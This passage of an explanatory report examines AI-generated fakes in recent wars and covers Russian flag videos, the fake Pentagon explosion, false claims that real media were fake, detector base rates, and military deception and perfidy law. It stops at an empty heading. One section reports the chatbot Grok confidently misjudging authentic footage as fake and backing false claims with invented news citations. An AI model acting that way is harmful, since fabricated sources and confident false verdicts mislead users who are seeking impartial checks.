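Israel had attacked the prison, so an editor who confirmed the strike might still have published the fake video. Demand for pictures was high, the strike was minutes old, and few people inside a bombed prison can film. The video supplied a clean, dramatic image of the gate opening, which suited the idea that the attack was a liberation. Iranian authorities later said the bombing had killed dozens of people, including staff and prisoners' relatives.

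Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced related posts to a network of more than 50 false accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. One account posted the video while the bombing was apparently still under way, and others then called on people to go to the prison and free the inmates. Citizen Lab concluded that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, was most likely running the network.

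The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the network knew of the attack in advance. The strikes lasted about an hour, and a generator can animate a still picture in minutes, so a well-prepared outsider could have made the video after the first bombs fell. Citizen Lab reached its conclusion by comparing possible sponsors, without direct evidence such as a leaked contract or a payment.

The network's posts attracted little genuine engagement, and no crowd stormed the prison. Anyone who obeyed the call would have had to walk towards an air strike and confront armed guards. The video spread much more widely than the call to act, which fits the pattern of the fabricated statements.

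### Flags over towns that Russia did not hold

Russian claims of success combine several of these methods. In May 2026 the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) warned that it was seeing more AI-generated footage of Russian flags along the front. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, described one clip that supposedly showed soldiers of Ukraine's 81st Airmobile Brigade surrendering and raising the Russian flag.

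ISW then identified 35 suspected videos from June to August 2026, including the one with the six-metre soldier at Bilyi Kolodyaz. Commercial detection software flagged at least ten of them, with high confidence, as altered by AI. The software appears to have linked the footage to two publicly available generators, Sora and Seedance. Detection software makes mistakes, and ISW found that newer fakes increasingly get past it. Territorial control is a useful second check, and Ukraine still held most of the settlements in question on 31 August.

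On 3 July President Putin held a staged meeting at which he and his commanders greatly exaggerated Russian gains in the city of Kostyantynivka. At least four suspected fake videos of soldiers waving flags there appeared that day and the next. According to a Kremlin aide, Putin stressed the city's capture in a telephone call with President Trump on 4 July. There is no evidence that Trump saw the videos or that they affected his views.

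Other videos contradicted reports of Ukrainian gains. On 12 August Zelensky announced that a counteroffensive had liberated 26 settlements. Two days later a Russian source posted footage of Russian soldiers supposedly still holding several of them, and the software flagged scenes from six of the settlements.

In October 2026, commanders told Putin that they had captured Dobropillia, a town in Donetsk Oblast, and the Russian Defence Ministry released fake drone footage of soldiers waving flags among the ruins. In one clip, the flag suddenly changes position, as if someone had attached it to the pole by its opposite edge. Ruslan Leviev, who heads the investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, told the Financial Times that neither video compression nor a faulty camera sensor could cause this. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains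 in Ukraine* (2026), which summarises the Financial Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian troops were still defending the town nearly three weeks after Putin announced its capture.

ISW calls the videos part of a deliberate campaign, but Daniel Mealie, who leads its work on satellite and map evidence, told the Financial Times that individual units seemed to be making them on their own initiative. Both could be true if a regiment fakes a flag video to satisfy its superiors and the ministry then finds it useful. The ministry reposted several of the clips despite their obvious flaws.

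The evidence that units acted under pressure comes from sources of uneven quality. Anonymous sources familiar with the Kremlin told the Financial Times that Putin's demand for progress no matter what encouraged commanders to invent it. Brigadier General Oleksandr Bakulin, who commands a Ukrainian corps in the area, said in remarks published by RBC-Ukraine that Russian officers had already reported Kostyantynivka captured and were now looking for evidence to support the report. He is fighting those officers, so he has a strong motive to discredit them.

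Less partisan evidence supports the same conclusion. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW, 2025) described a "pervasive culture of lying" in the Russian military months before it began reporting the wave of flag videos. Russian pro-war bloggers, who would prefer real victories, mock the practice as "neural flag-sticking". The reported dismissals also support it. If the regiment commander near Dobropillia lost his post for presenting altered videos as evidence, at least some of his superiors were not part of the deception. But they may have punished him because the fakes had become embarrassing, and ISW could not say whether the dismissal was part of a wider effort against false reporting.

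AI sometimes substitutes for an older and more dangerous way of faking a capture. Ukraine's National Guard says that Russian soldiers slip into the edges of villages in pairs to film themselves with a flag, and that Ukrainian troops then kill them. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, sources in the Ukrainian command told BBC News Ukraine that such infiltration was still the main method and that Russian units turned to AI when they could not get even a small group in.

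The practice continued after the press exposed it. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) covers a clip posted on 15 November that claimed to show a Russian artillery strike in the city of Druzhkivka. ISW cited the clip as AI-altered. The clip credited the 3rd Army Corps, which ISW had already linked to suspected fakes.

Fabricated satellite images may come next. Google added an image generator to Google Earth in 2026 but withdrew it after misleading reconstructions spread. The Institute for the Study of War expects Russian sources to try similar tools. That would be a serious problem for analysts, who use satellite images to check footage of battles and captured towns.

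### When headquarters believes the footage

An army can end up basing its plans on advances that its own soldiers faked. *Venäjän joukoissa leviää tekoälyhuijaus, sotilaita lähetetään verilöylyyn* (Rydman, 2026) describes how this happens, drawing on a British military historian's summary of a post by a Russian war blogger who calls himself Admin. In his account, a drone operator flies an ordinary Mavic over the village his unit was supposed to take and records a short video. Someone uses AI to add a soldier waving a flag. The battalion sends the video to the regiment, whose commander doesn't know it is false and passes it up. Headquarters then plans as if the village had been captured, and the next troops to arrive walk into Ukrainian positions.

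A person familiar with Putin's thinking gave the Financial Times a similar account, which McHardy (2026) quotes in *Putin Humiliated as His Troops Are Caught Faking Victories*. The source said that each officer boasts of the capture to his superior, and "by the time they're done reporting they've already retreated". Troops are then ordered to take the next place, on the assumption that Russia still holds the first. The source blamed this for a huge number of losses.

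Armies made false reports long before AI, and a headquarters that distrusts its officers can ask them for video. AI weakens that check. In an example with invented numbers, a headquarters orders its units to take 100 villages. They capture 40 and film a flag in each. In the other 60, a unit can fake a capture only by sending men to die raising a flag, so units do this in only 10% of cases, or six villages. Headquarters then has 46 videos, of which 40 (87%) show a real capture. If units can instead add the flag on a computer, they might do so in 60% of the failures, or 36 villages. Now only 40 of 76 videos (53%) show a real capture, and an officer who plans around any one of them is wrong almost half the time.

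A headquarters could ignore all flag videos, but then the 40 units that told the truth would lose their proof too. It could also send its own drone to check, but this works only if someone in the chain of command wants to know the answer. A colonel who has already reported success to a general may not want to find out.

It is not known how often troops have died this way. Neither the blogger nor the Financial Times's source named a battle or gave a casualty figure, and a false report without video could have led to the same orders. The blogger did say that after he shared an official announcement that Russia had taken a village, soldiers at the front wrote to tell him that the Ukrainians were still there.

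### A false explosion and the stock market

On the morning of 22 May 2023, an apparently AI-generated picture of black smoke beside a large building spread on Twitter as a photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon. Accounts with paid verification badges shared it, including one that posed as part of the news company Bloomberg.

Within minutes the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3%. The companies in the index were worth roughly $35 trillion at the time, so the fall cut their value on paper by about $100 billion. The index recovered quickly, and the local fire department and the Pentagon's police confirmed that there had been no explosion.

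The actual losses were far smaller. Investors who didn't trade were unaffected, while those who sold at the bottom lost money to the buyers, and no public record shows how much. The picture is the most likely cause, given the timing of this fall and recovery, though markets move by 0.3% for many reasons.

Some of those who sold may not have believed the explosion had happened. Some trading programs react to headlines without anyone reading them, and a trader who suspected a hoax could still sell because he expected others to panic.

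The picture was also about as easy to disprove as an invented event can be, whereas nobody in Dobropillia could have checked the footage so quickly. The supposed explosion was in daylight beside one of the best-guarded buildings in the world, with a fire station nearby and thousands of people able to look out of a window.

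## Real recordings dismissed as fakes

People who know that convincing fakes exist may assume that a genuine recording is one of them. In signal detection terms, they have raised their threshold for belief so high that they reject true reports along with false ones. This can make it much harder to prove that something happened than to disprove a false report, such as the one in May 2023 of a fire at the Pentagon, which anyone nearby could see was untrue. A shortage of trustworthy information and a strong wish for a particular answer can help fakes spread, but can also make people more likely to dismiss true reports.

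### The rumour that Netanyahu was dead

By the second week of the 2026 Iran war, many social media users were claiming that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces the rumour to 9 March, when people posted footage of a burning house and said that an Iranian missile had killed Netanyahu's brother. The footage was unrelated to his family. The same day, users noticed that two American envoys had cancelled a trip to Israel. On 11 March, Netanyahu missed a meeting of his military cabinet, and a video appeared of a man who resembled him lying on rubble, surrounded by workers, one of whom suddenly disappears.

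Each of these items was weak evidence, but together they seemed to need explaining. Netanyahu had also not held a press briefing from the start of the war on 28 February until 12 March. A blurry still from that briefing seemed to show six fingers on his right hand. The apparent sixth finger was the edge of his palm, and the full recording shows five fingers on each hand throughout. Fact-checkers quickly pointed this out, but one X post about the fingers drew nearly five million views, according to *What's real anymore?*, Chopra's (2026) report for the news agency AFP. Extra fingers were also an outdated sign of a fake, since the best generators had largely stopped producing them.

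On 13 March people took a television interview with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as a sign that Netanyahu was dead, because someone off camera called Bessent away to see President Trump. One post making this claim had 8.3 million views. Two days later, Iran's state news agency reported that the Revolutionary Guards had vowed to kill Netanyahu if he was still alive.

Netanyahu released three more videos, and doubters found something wrong with each.

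| Date | Video | Supposed sign of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Press briefing | A sixth finger |
| 15 March | Ordering coffee in a Jerusalem café and holding up both hands | Coffee that doesn't spill; a screen on the counter dated 2024 |
| 16 March | Greeting people outdoors | A ring that disappears |
| 17 March | Walking with the US ambassador, who says Trump sent him to check on Netanyahu | Ears of the wrong shape |

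The ring almost certainly disappeared because of video compression or dropped frames. The date on the screen was in 2026. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and its interior matched a video that a design company had published in September 2025.

The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, though some of those posts were presumably jokes or denials. Nobody seems to have surveyed Israelis or Iranians about the rumour.

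The new videos did little to persuade committed doubters. Someone who thinks a government is using AI to hide its leader's death expects it to release reassuring videos, so another one gives him no reason to change his mind. He also gets more frames to search for flaws, and almost any compressed video has some. Tal Hagin, an analyst who investigates wartime footage, told Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, that people started with their conclusion and looked for evidence to fit it. When someone disproved the claim about a sixth finger, they moved on to the next oddity without reconsidering the rest.

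Evidence from people outside the prime minister's office was harder to dismiss. The government would have needed the café's help to fake the visit, and every additional witness makes such a plot less likely. The ambassador was a weaker witness because his government was fighting on Israel's side.

### Wrong verdicts from chatbots and detectors

Many people who wanted an impartial judgement asked Grok, the chatbot built into X. On 13 March it wrongly counted six fingers in the press briefing and called them "a classic AI artifact". It also labelled the café video a deepfake. Sam Gregory, head of the human rights organisation WITNESS, told Chowdhury that Grok had backed other false claims about footage from Iran with invented citations to the New York Times and Al Jazeera. A chatbot's answer can sound equally confident with or without real analysis behind it, and users may mistake it for a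 neutral technical finding.

Community Notes also failed when a note on the 16 March video labelled the footage fake because of the missing ring. Notes require agreement between raters with differing views, which guards against partisanship, but people who disagree about politics can still make the same mistake about how compression affects the image of a ring.

Chowdhury describes a more careful examination of the café video. The Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM sent it to WITNESS, which passed it to three independent teams of experts. They checked the lip movements, looked for a swapped face, and tested whether the muscles and eyes moved naturally. Some of their tools flagged the pixels around the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the sharp contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. They thought the smooth skin and blurred background probably came from a phone's portrait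 mode. All three teams found no significant evidence of AI manipulation and concluded that the video was very likely authentic.

GetReal Security, a detection company, also found no sign of AI. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results. Doubters shared another tool's rating of the café video as "96.9 percent AI-generated".

Readers can't treat a figure like that as the probability that the video is fake unless they know how common fakes are among the videos being tested. In a made-up example, suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real videos, and 2% of the videos are fake. Out of 10,000 videos, 200 are fake and 9,800 are real. The detector flags 180 of the fakes and 490 of the real videos, so only 180 of its 670 alarms, or about 27%, are right.

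The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = (b × s) ÷ [b × s + (1 − b) × f]

Here b is the share of videos that are fake, s is the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f is the share of real videos that it wrongly flags. If b rises from 2% to 20%, the share of alarms that are correct rises from 27% to 82%. The same detector can therefore be useful for checking an account known for posting AI clips but misleading for checking a prime minister's official account. Hagin similarly says that calling a video on an official government account fake requires much stronger proof than calling a random TikTok video fake.

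If 2% of videos are fake, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.2% of real ones for nine in ten of its flags to be correct. It is more reliable when it doesn't flag a video, since only 20 of the 9,330 unflagged videos are fake.

People can also try one tool after another until they get the answer they want. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 5% of real videos, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given real video is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Actual detectors share some weaknesses, so the true figure is probably lower. But a doubter can post a screenshot of the one result that supports them, and the people who see it don't know how many other tools gave the opposite result.

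Some of the technical evidence people post is invented. On 1 March the Iranian photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. A self-described visual effects artist then posted coloured "heatmaps" that supposedly showed the pictures were AI-generated. In *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026), a specialist in image authenticity says the heatmaps themselves look AI-generated, partly because their legend makes no sense. Kouchari published his unedited photographs beside the edited ones, though he did not expect this to persuade his accusers. A second photographer had recorded the same scene seconds after him from another position.

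A self-described research institute ran a real forensic technique on a New York Times photograph of a crowd in Tehran. But it used a screenshot of an Instagram post instead of the original file, so the test picked up flaws that the screenshot had added. The institute's thread calling the picture fabricated drew more than 600,000 views.

People often dismissed real media as fake even in 2022, when image and video generators were less capable. Twomey and colleagues studied 1,231 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine, and counted 60 cases in which people called real media fake and only 11 in which they correctly identified a deepfake. Much of the suspicion concerned leaders. When a flaw in a video made Vladimir Putin's hand seem to pass through a microphone, some users decided that he was ill or in hiding and that a deepfake had taken his place. Another 21 tweets called the whole war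 a deepfake.

When most of what accusers examine is real, they will make many mistakes, as the detector does, so the 60 errors do not prove that they were unusually bad at spotting fakes. The sample also exaggerates doubt, because the researchers searched for tweets containing the word "deepfake", which left out anyone who believed a fake without suspecting it. They could not always tell serious claims from jokes either.

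### Rejecting a fake for other reasons

Social media users following the war in Sudan have rejected both a fake recording of a general and a politician's false claim that a real recording was fake. Mohamed found that much of this apparent good judgement had little to do with spotting AI. Mohamed sorted the most-liked comments under posts on X by whether they expressed trust or distrust, then coded up to three reasons in each distrustful comment and went through the labels three times.

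An Israeli news presenter had posted the fake, a recording of the army's leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan. Of the comments, 82.1% expressed distrust, but only 10.3% of the coded reasons mentioned AI. Another 19.2% concerned factual claims, such as the caption's statement that al-Burhan headed the Muslim Brotherhood, and 15.1% expressed support for him or the army. In 16.4%, the commenter accepted the recording and objected only to how the presenter had described it.

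In a real leaked recording, the politician Mubarak Ardol and others discussed Sudan's 2018 revolution in embarrassing terms. In July 2023 Ardol claimed that opponents had made the recording with AI from public samples of the speakers' voices. Of 105 comments on his statement, 91.4% expressed distrust of him and 1.9% expressed belief.

This time commenters paid more attention to the recording. In 35.2% of the reasons given, they doubted that AI could have made it. They pointed out that its three speakers talked over one another, used local slang and shared private jokes, which they thought AI could not yet do. Others demanded that Ardol take responsibility for his words (23.4%) or cited his reputation (16.4%). A few (5.5%) thought he was too unimportant for anyone to fake.

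Most commenters were right both times, but they could have rejected the fake and the false claim of fakery without listening to either recording, just by disbelieving the person posting. That rule fails when a trusted source posts a fake or a distrusted one posts something real. The argument about overlapping voices is better, but it weakens as generators improve. Mohamed therefore warns that the low number of people deceived is falsely reassuring.

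The study has serious limits. It compares only two posts, and the most-liked comments show what an account's audience approves of, which may differ from what most viewers think. The label "distrust" covers both doubts about a recording and disagreement with its caption. Nobody asked the commenters whether the recording was real, so Mohamed had to infer their beliefs from their comments.

In a survey, people answered more direct questions about another Sudanese rumour. Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that its main opponent, General Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, was dead. Dagalo, known as Hemedti, leads the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. When he appeared in new videos, the army's supporters said the videos showed a twin or a humanoid robot, or were made with AI. Deepfake detection did not support the AI claim.

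The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later asked people about the rumour that one of the two most powerful men in the war was dead. Of 557 respondents, 33.1% said they had felt happy when they heard it. Of the 378 who had since seen a video of him, 52.6% believed it was real. The remaining 47.4% either distrusted it or were unsure, which are very different positions because an unsure person may just be waiting for better evidence.

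Mohamed thinks the rumour spread partly because people wanted it to be true. Some saw Hemedti's death as deserved punishment, while others hoped it would end the war. The survey is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it, because the reported figures do not show whether the people who had felt happy were the ones who rejected the videos.

### The graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American strikes hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. According to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), some accounts run by the Iranian opposition abroad immediately called the photograph AI-generated. Later checks confirmed that it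 was authentic.

The liar's dividend usually benefits people hiding their own conduct, but these accusers had not bombed the school. They opposed the Iranian government, which had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, and some may have sincerely believed it was lying again. The bereaved families then had to prove that their children had died.

People had some reason to suspect official Iranian pictures. After the same strike, an official Iranian account posted an image of a child's backpack smeared with blood and dust, which AFP found was very likely AI-generated. Chopra quotes a Reddit user who did not mind because "the meaning is real". But a fake picture of a real atrocity gives people a reason to doubt genuine pictures.

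People also could not rely on established news organisations to filter out every fake. DW reported that AI-manipulated pictures from an Iranian agency, SalamPix, had reached the German magazine Der Spiegel and the broadcaster RTL through reputable photo agencies. SalamPix had supplied them to the French agency Abaca Press, which also distributed Kouchari's genuine photographs from Niloofar Square. A reader who knew this had good reason to ask for corroboration of Kouchari's pictures, but not to declare them fake, especially since a second photographer had recorded the same scene.

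Fakes about the Iranian government's crimes can help it in the same way. Its forces killed thousands of protesters in January 2026. In April a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran, claiming it showed the killings. Alimardani and Rigot argue that once fact-checkers had exposed the image, the government could use it to cast doubt on all evidence of the massacres.

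They also argue that a false accusation succeeds if it creates "an interval of doubt", even if someone later disproves it. This is plausible, because attention to an atrocity may fade before the checks are finished. But they rely on individual cases and do not measure how many people doubted the Minab photograph or for how long.

Doubt is most dangerous when people doubt a warning. During the war of June 2025, some Iranians assumed that their government was exaggerating the deaths from Israeli strikes until they saw the damage for themselves. Many also distrusted Israel's warnings to evacuate parts of Tehran. The warnings were often vague, and some came in the middle of the night during an internet blackout. AI-generated alerts and fake official messages were circulating at the same time.

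Under the rule about precautions, people should act on even a doubtful warning if leaving is easy. But Israel was asking millions of people to leave at once, and a family that went out into a city under attack might have been in more danger than if it had stayed at home. No one knows how many people died because they disbelieved a genuine warning.

### Whether calling a recording fake works

During the Iran war, President Trump wrote that buildings and ships shown on fire were not burning and that AI had generated the pictures. Some of the footage was fake, but such a sweeping claim discredits the real footage too. Researchers have tested whether such claims help the people who make them, but only with political scandals.

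*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the largest set of experiments. The researchers had 15,287 American adults read about or watch a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, the politician then either made no response or falsely claimed that the story or video was fake. One version of the claim stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, while the other blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally round.

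The table shows how much each version increased support for the politician compared with silence, in standard deviations. The figures for written reports combine several experiments.

| False claim | Written report | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can tell what is true" | 0.17 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

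The claims clearly worked against written reports. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who read about the scandal with no response from the politician said they would not support him or her. When the politician responded with a false claim, this fell to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat more favourable towards the politician.

Only one of the four tests involving video found an effect. That test took place just after the 2022 US elections, when party loyalties may have been unusually strong. The share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22% in the 2021 experiment to 8%. The two experiments recruited participants through different companies as well, so the researchers could not tell which of these differences explained the result.

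Deepfakes may have given liars little advantage they did not already have. In an experiment with 2,996 people, a politician who called a story misinformation gained more support than one who apologised, but not significantly more than one who just denied the story.

A newer experiment found a large effect for video. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). Participants imagined finding it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the clip a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated one politician's leadership ability at 4.39 after the lie and 2.97 after the apology. The other's ratings were 4.07 and 3.01.

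But an apology confirms the accusation, so a lie can outperform it much more easily than it can outperform silence. The lie also made people more inclined to think the clip was manipulated, but in the researchers' analysis this accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. Much of the rest may reflect what people think of a politician who admits to being drunk at work. Most of the participants were students, and the politicians were foreigners they probably knew little about.

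Schiff and colleagues found that a false claim of fakery did not significantly reduce general trust in the media compared with silence, and Grohmann and colleagues found the same when comparing it with an apology. But each participant saw only one or two such claims, while people following a war may see dozens in a week.

The evidence against an army accused of a massacre also differs from the evidence against a politician caught on camera. At first, the outside world may have only written reports and survivors' accounts, and false claims worked best against written reports in the experiments. Any pictures that get out may show very little. In January 2026, people in Iran sent WITNESS several photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz. The photographs showed only the ground, because anyone who raised a phone higher risked being seen.

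## Military doctrine on deception and on verifying orders

A government that wants people to believe its pictures of an atrocity has good reason not to become known for faking video. Its armed forces may still be tempted to fake an enemy general's orders, and they must stop their own soldiers from obeying fake orders. Military doctrine, the official guidance on how forces plan and fight, is relevant to both problems, although the main American manuals were written before convincing deepfakes became cheap to make.

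### Deceiving commanders and influencing the public

American doctrine separates deceiving enemy decision makers from influencing foreign populations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4* covers military deception, which aims to mislead a particular decision maker into doing something useful to the deceiver. Because belief alone isn't enough, planners have to ask whether he will see the false evidence, what he will conclude from it, and what he will then do.

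The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) gives the example of an attack along a route called Axis Montana. The aim is to make the enemy keep his armoured reserve out of the way until 36 hours after the operation begins. Planners work backwards from that aim to identify the commander who controls the reserve, what he would have to believe, and the "conduits" that bring him information, such as spies, sensors and the news media.

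Military deception can make an enemy less certain or convince them of something false. The Allies did both before the D-Day landings. They threatened invasions through Norway and the Balkans to keep the Germans guessing, and convinced them that any landing in France would come at the Pas-de-Calais. A fake surrender order is meant to convince people of something false, while a stream of contradictory fakes could create doubt even if nobody believed any of them.

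The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Information Support Operations* describes psychological operations as a way to change attitudes and behaviour. They are aimed at foreign groups, which can include civilians and even friendly populations. They are mostly truthful for a practical reason. According to the deception manual, no law or policy requires this, but an audience that catches the military lying will not believe its next message. One common message tells enemy soldiers how to surrender safely. It works only if the soldiers trust it, and they would be less likely to trust an army that had faked their president's surrender.

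| | Military deception | Tactical deception | Psychological operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Decision makers on the other side | Enemy decision makers, sometimes lower-ranking fighters | Foreign groups, including civilians |
| Purpose | Support a campaign or major operation | Give a local commander an advantage | Change attitudes and behaviour |
| Approval | Senior joint commands, under Pentagon-wide rules | Two levels above the commander who plans it | Secretary of Defense for the programme; authorised commanders for each product |
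| Content | False | False | Generally true |

Under these rules, a brigade's deception plan would normally go to the corps, two levels up. A fake surrender video could fall into more than one category. It would be deception if an army slipped it into the enemy's command network to fool one general. Posting it on Telegram for soldiers and their families would look much more like a psychological operation, and would break with the usual practice of telling the truth.

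US deception planners may not target or mislead the US public, Congress or the American news media, and psychological operations are by definition aimed at foreign audiences. The joint manual also requires a review of every deception to eliminate, minimise or mitigate the chance of influencing Americans by accident. Avoiding such influence is feasible with a false radio message in a remote area, but a deepfake of a foreign president on X would reach American users within minutes, and American newspapers would probably report it. A cloned voice on an enemy radio network would be much easier to reconcile with the rules.

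The Army manual also tells planners to decide in advance how a deception will end, and how to warn friendly forces if the enemy sees through it. A deception that uses fake video is harder to end than one that uses dummy tanks, because nobody can recall a video once strangers have copied it.

### Recent changes, allies and rivals

Before its 2019 manual, the Army relied on deception doctrine written for all the armed services. Marcec (2019), in *Combined Arms Center releases new Army-specific military deception doctrine*, explains that deception methods were traditionally classified and needed high-level approval, whereas manuals are meant to educate people at lower levels. Some officers now want squads to use deception too. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026), an American online magazine, argues that squads should set up false observation posts and heated empty tents, because a drone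 can now find a single fighting position. The article still treats the 2019 manual as current but says it has gaps. Another Small Wars Journal article describes new Army training and doctrine that would give ordinary divisions their own specialists in influence and deception.

Local commanders can decide when to use decoy tents because only the enemy's drones are likely to see them, but a deepfake made by a squad could cause a diplomatic crisis.

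The main change at the top of the Pentagon so far has been to restore the name "psychological operations", which it had dropped in 2010 because of its sinister associations. Secretary Pete Hegseth made the change in a one-page memo, *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (Department of War, 2025), which he signed on 2 December 2025. He also ordered officials to revise the governing instruction to match. The memo does not mention synthetic media. DefenseScoop (2025) noted that some of the services had updated their methods of deception or psychological operations in recent years.

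Practitioners also complain about delay. Small Wars Journal's *What Strategy Demands from Influence Practitioners* (2026) imagines an operator who has waited more than 72 hours for permission to publish truthful material, while a deepfake of an allied commander committing a war crime has had three million views. The complaint is reasonable, and the joint manual on influence itself calls for quick approval at the lowest practical level. The complaint is an argument for releasing true replies faster, but not for relaxing control over fakes.

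Allied doctrine can also bind American officers. When they serve under a multinational command such as NATO's, they follow the allied procedures that the United States has ratified, and others that are consistent with American law.

Claims about rival armies are harder to assess. New America, a Washington think tank, argues that a "deception gap" has very likely opened between authoritarian and democratic militaries because of new technology and a cultural predisposition to deceive. Nobody has a good measure of cultural predisposition. Russia's conduct is better evidence, since its Defence Ministry released fake drone footage from Dobropillia. But similar fakes reportedly misled Russian headquarters, so an army that deceives more readily does not necessarily gain by it. China has not fought a war in these years, so it has no comparable record.

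### Whether a fake surrender order is perfidy

The law of war permits many deceptions, known as ruses, such as camouflage, decoys and mock attacks. It prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting his trust in a legal protection. Price (2020) traces the modern rule against perfidy from the Hague Regulations of 1907, which banned treacherous killing, to Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions.

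A fake violates Article 37 only if its maker leads enemies to believe that the law protects them or obliges them to protect someone else, and intends to betray that belief. Someone must also be killed, injured or captured as a result, so a fake that nobody acts on does not violate the article, whatever its maker intended.

The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol and dispute part of the rule, as the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* notes. The American manuals prohibit killing or wounding by perfidy but leave out capture. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, quotes the Pentagon's view that some such deceptions may be lawful if they are meant to take prisoners.

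*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) discusses the fake videos of Ukrainian officials calling for surrender. It concludes that such a call is perfidy if it simulates protected status with intent to deceive, but it barely argues the point. *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions* (Akkuş, 2025) gives a reason, which is that the law protects people who have surrendered, so a fake order to surrender makes use of that protection. A soldier who obeys the order puts down his rifle relying on the enemy not to shoot.

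The opposing argument is that the soldier obeys because he trusts his president, and the president's authority is not a protection under the law of war. If his captors treat him properly as a prisoner, they have not betrayed his expectation of legal protection. Soldiers have also long regarded this kind of trick as fair. The Army manual lists false orders in the enemy commander's name among legitimate ruses. So does the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding expert guide to the law of cyber operations, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The new era of disinformation wars*.

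Völkerrechtsblog's example is a fake order to retreat. This is an easier case than surrender because retreating soldiers don't rely on any legal protection, so applying the same conclusion to surrender requires further argument. Akkuş calls a fake withdrawal order clear perfidy in one passage and probably lawful in another.

The opposing argument is the stronger one for a video like the Zelensky fake, but small changes to the facts would alter the answer.

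| What the attacker does | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes an order that sends enemy troops to the wrong place | Ruse | They trust their commander, not a legal protection |
| Fakes an order to surrender, then takes prisoners and treats them lawfully | Probably a ruse | They receive the protection they expected |
| Fakes an order to surrender, planning to shoot those who obey | Perfidy | They trusted a protection that the attacker meant to betray |
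| Fakes news that his own troops are surrendering, then attacks | Perfidy | The enemy held fire because the law required it |
| Fakes a Red Cross invitation to peace talks, then ambushes the delegates | Perfidy | The delegates trusted a protected organisation |

The fourth case comes from Eric Jensen and Summer Crocket's *"Deepfakes" and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2020). A commander in the invented Blue Republic receives a fake video in which his own chief of defence staff announces that the enemy, Redland, has surrendered and tells him to stand down and receive Redland's troops. The troops then enter the city and attack. Although the video shows a Blue officer, it is perfidy because it announces Redland's surrender, and Blue's soldiers lowered their guard out of respect for the law.

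A fake video announcing a ceasefire might also be prohibited. The Army manual prohibits pretending that hostilities have ended, or that relations are friendly, to gain a military advantage. An attacker who faked a president saying "we have lost, lay down your arms" would therefore have a stronger legal position than one who faked a president saying "both sides have agreed to stop firing" and then opened fire.

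### Fakes meant for civilians

Article 51(2) of Additional Protocol I prohibits acts or threats of violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians. Additional Protocol II has a similar rule for civil wars. Jensen and Crocket think a deepfake that falsely announced a nuclear or biological attack could break the rule. A post on Völkerrechtsblog considers a fake conversation in which a president and his military commander discuss an imminent nuclear strike on another country's capital. It concludes that existing law would probably allow the fake, no matter how much panic it caused.

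They disagree about what counts as violence. The Tallinn Manual gives the example of a tweet that falsely reports a deadly epidemic in order to cause panic. Its experts did not consider the tweet an attack or a threat of one. By that reasoning, a false report of someone else's violence is not a threat either. The nuclear example is harder, because viewers would hear what sounds like a real plan to kill them. A state that used a fake to announce that it would soon commit a massacre would be threatening violence in the ordinary sense, and Article 51(2) would fit much better.

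Article 57(1) may restrict more fakes in practice. It requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including those that are not attacks. In the Blue Republic story, civilians hear the false news of surrender, leave their shelters to celebrate and are caught in the assault. Jensen and Crocket think Redland may also have breached this duty. The false Putin broadcast of June 2023 raises the same issue because it told families near the border to leave their homes during heavy shelling. If a state made the broadcast, its planners should have considered what would happen to families on the road.

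### A review before any government deepfake

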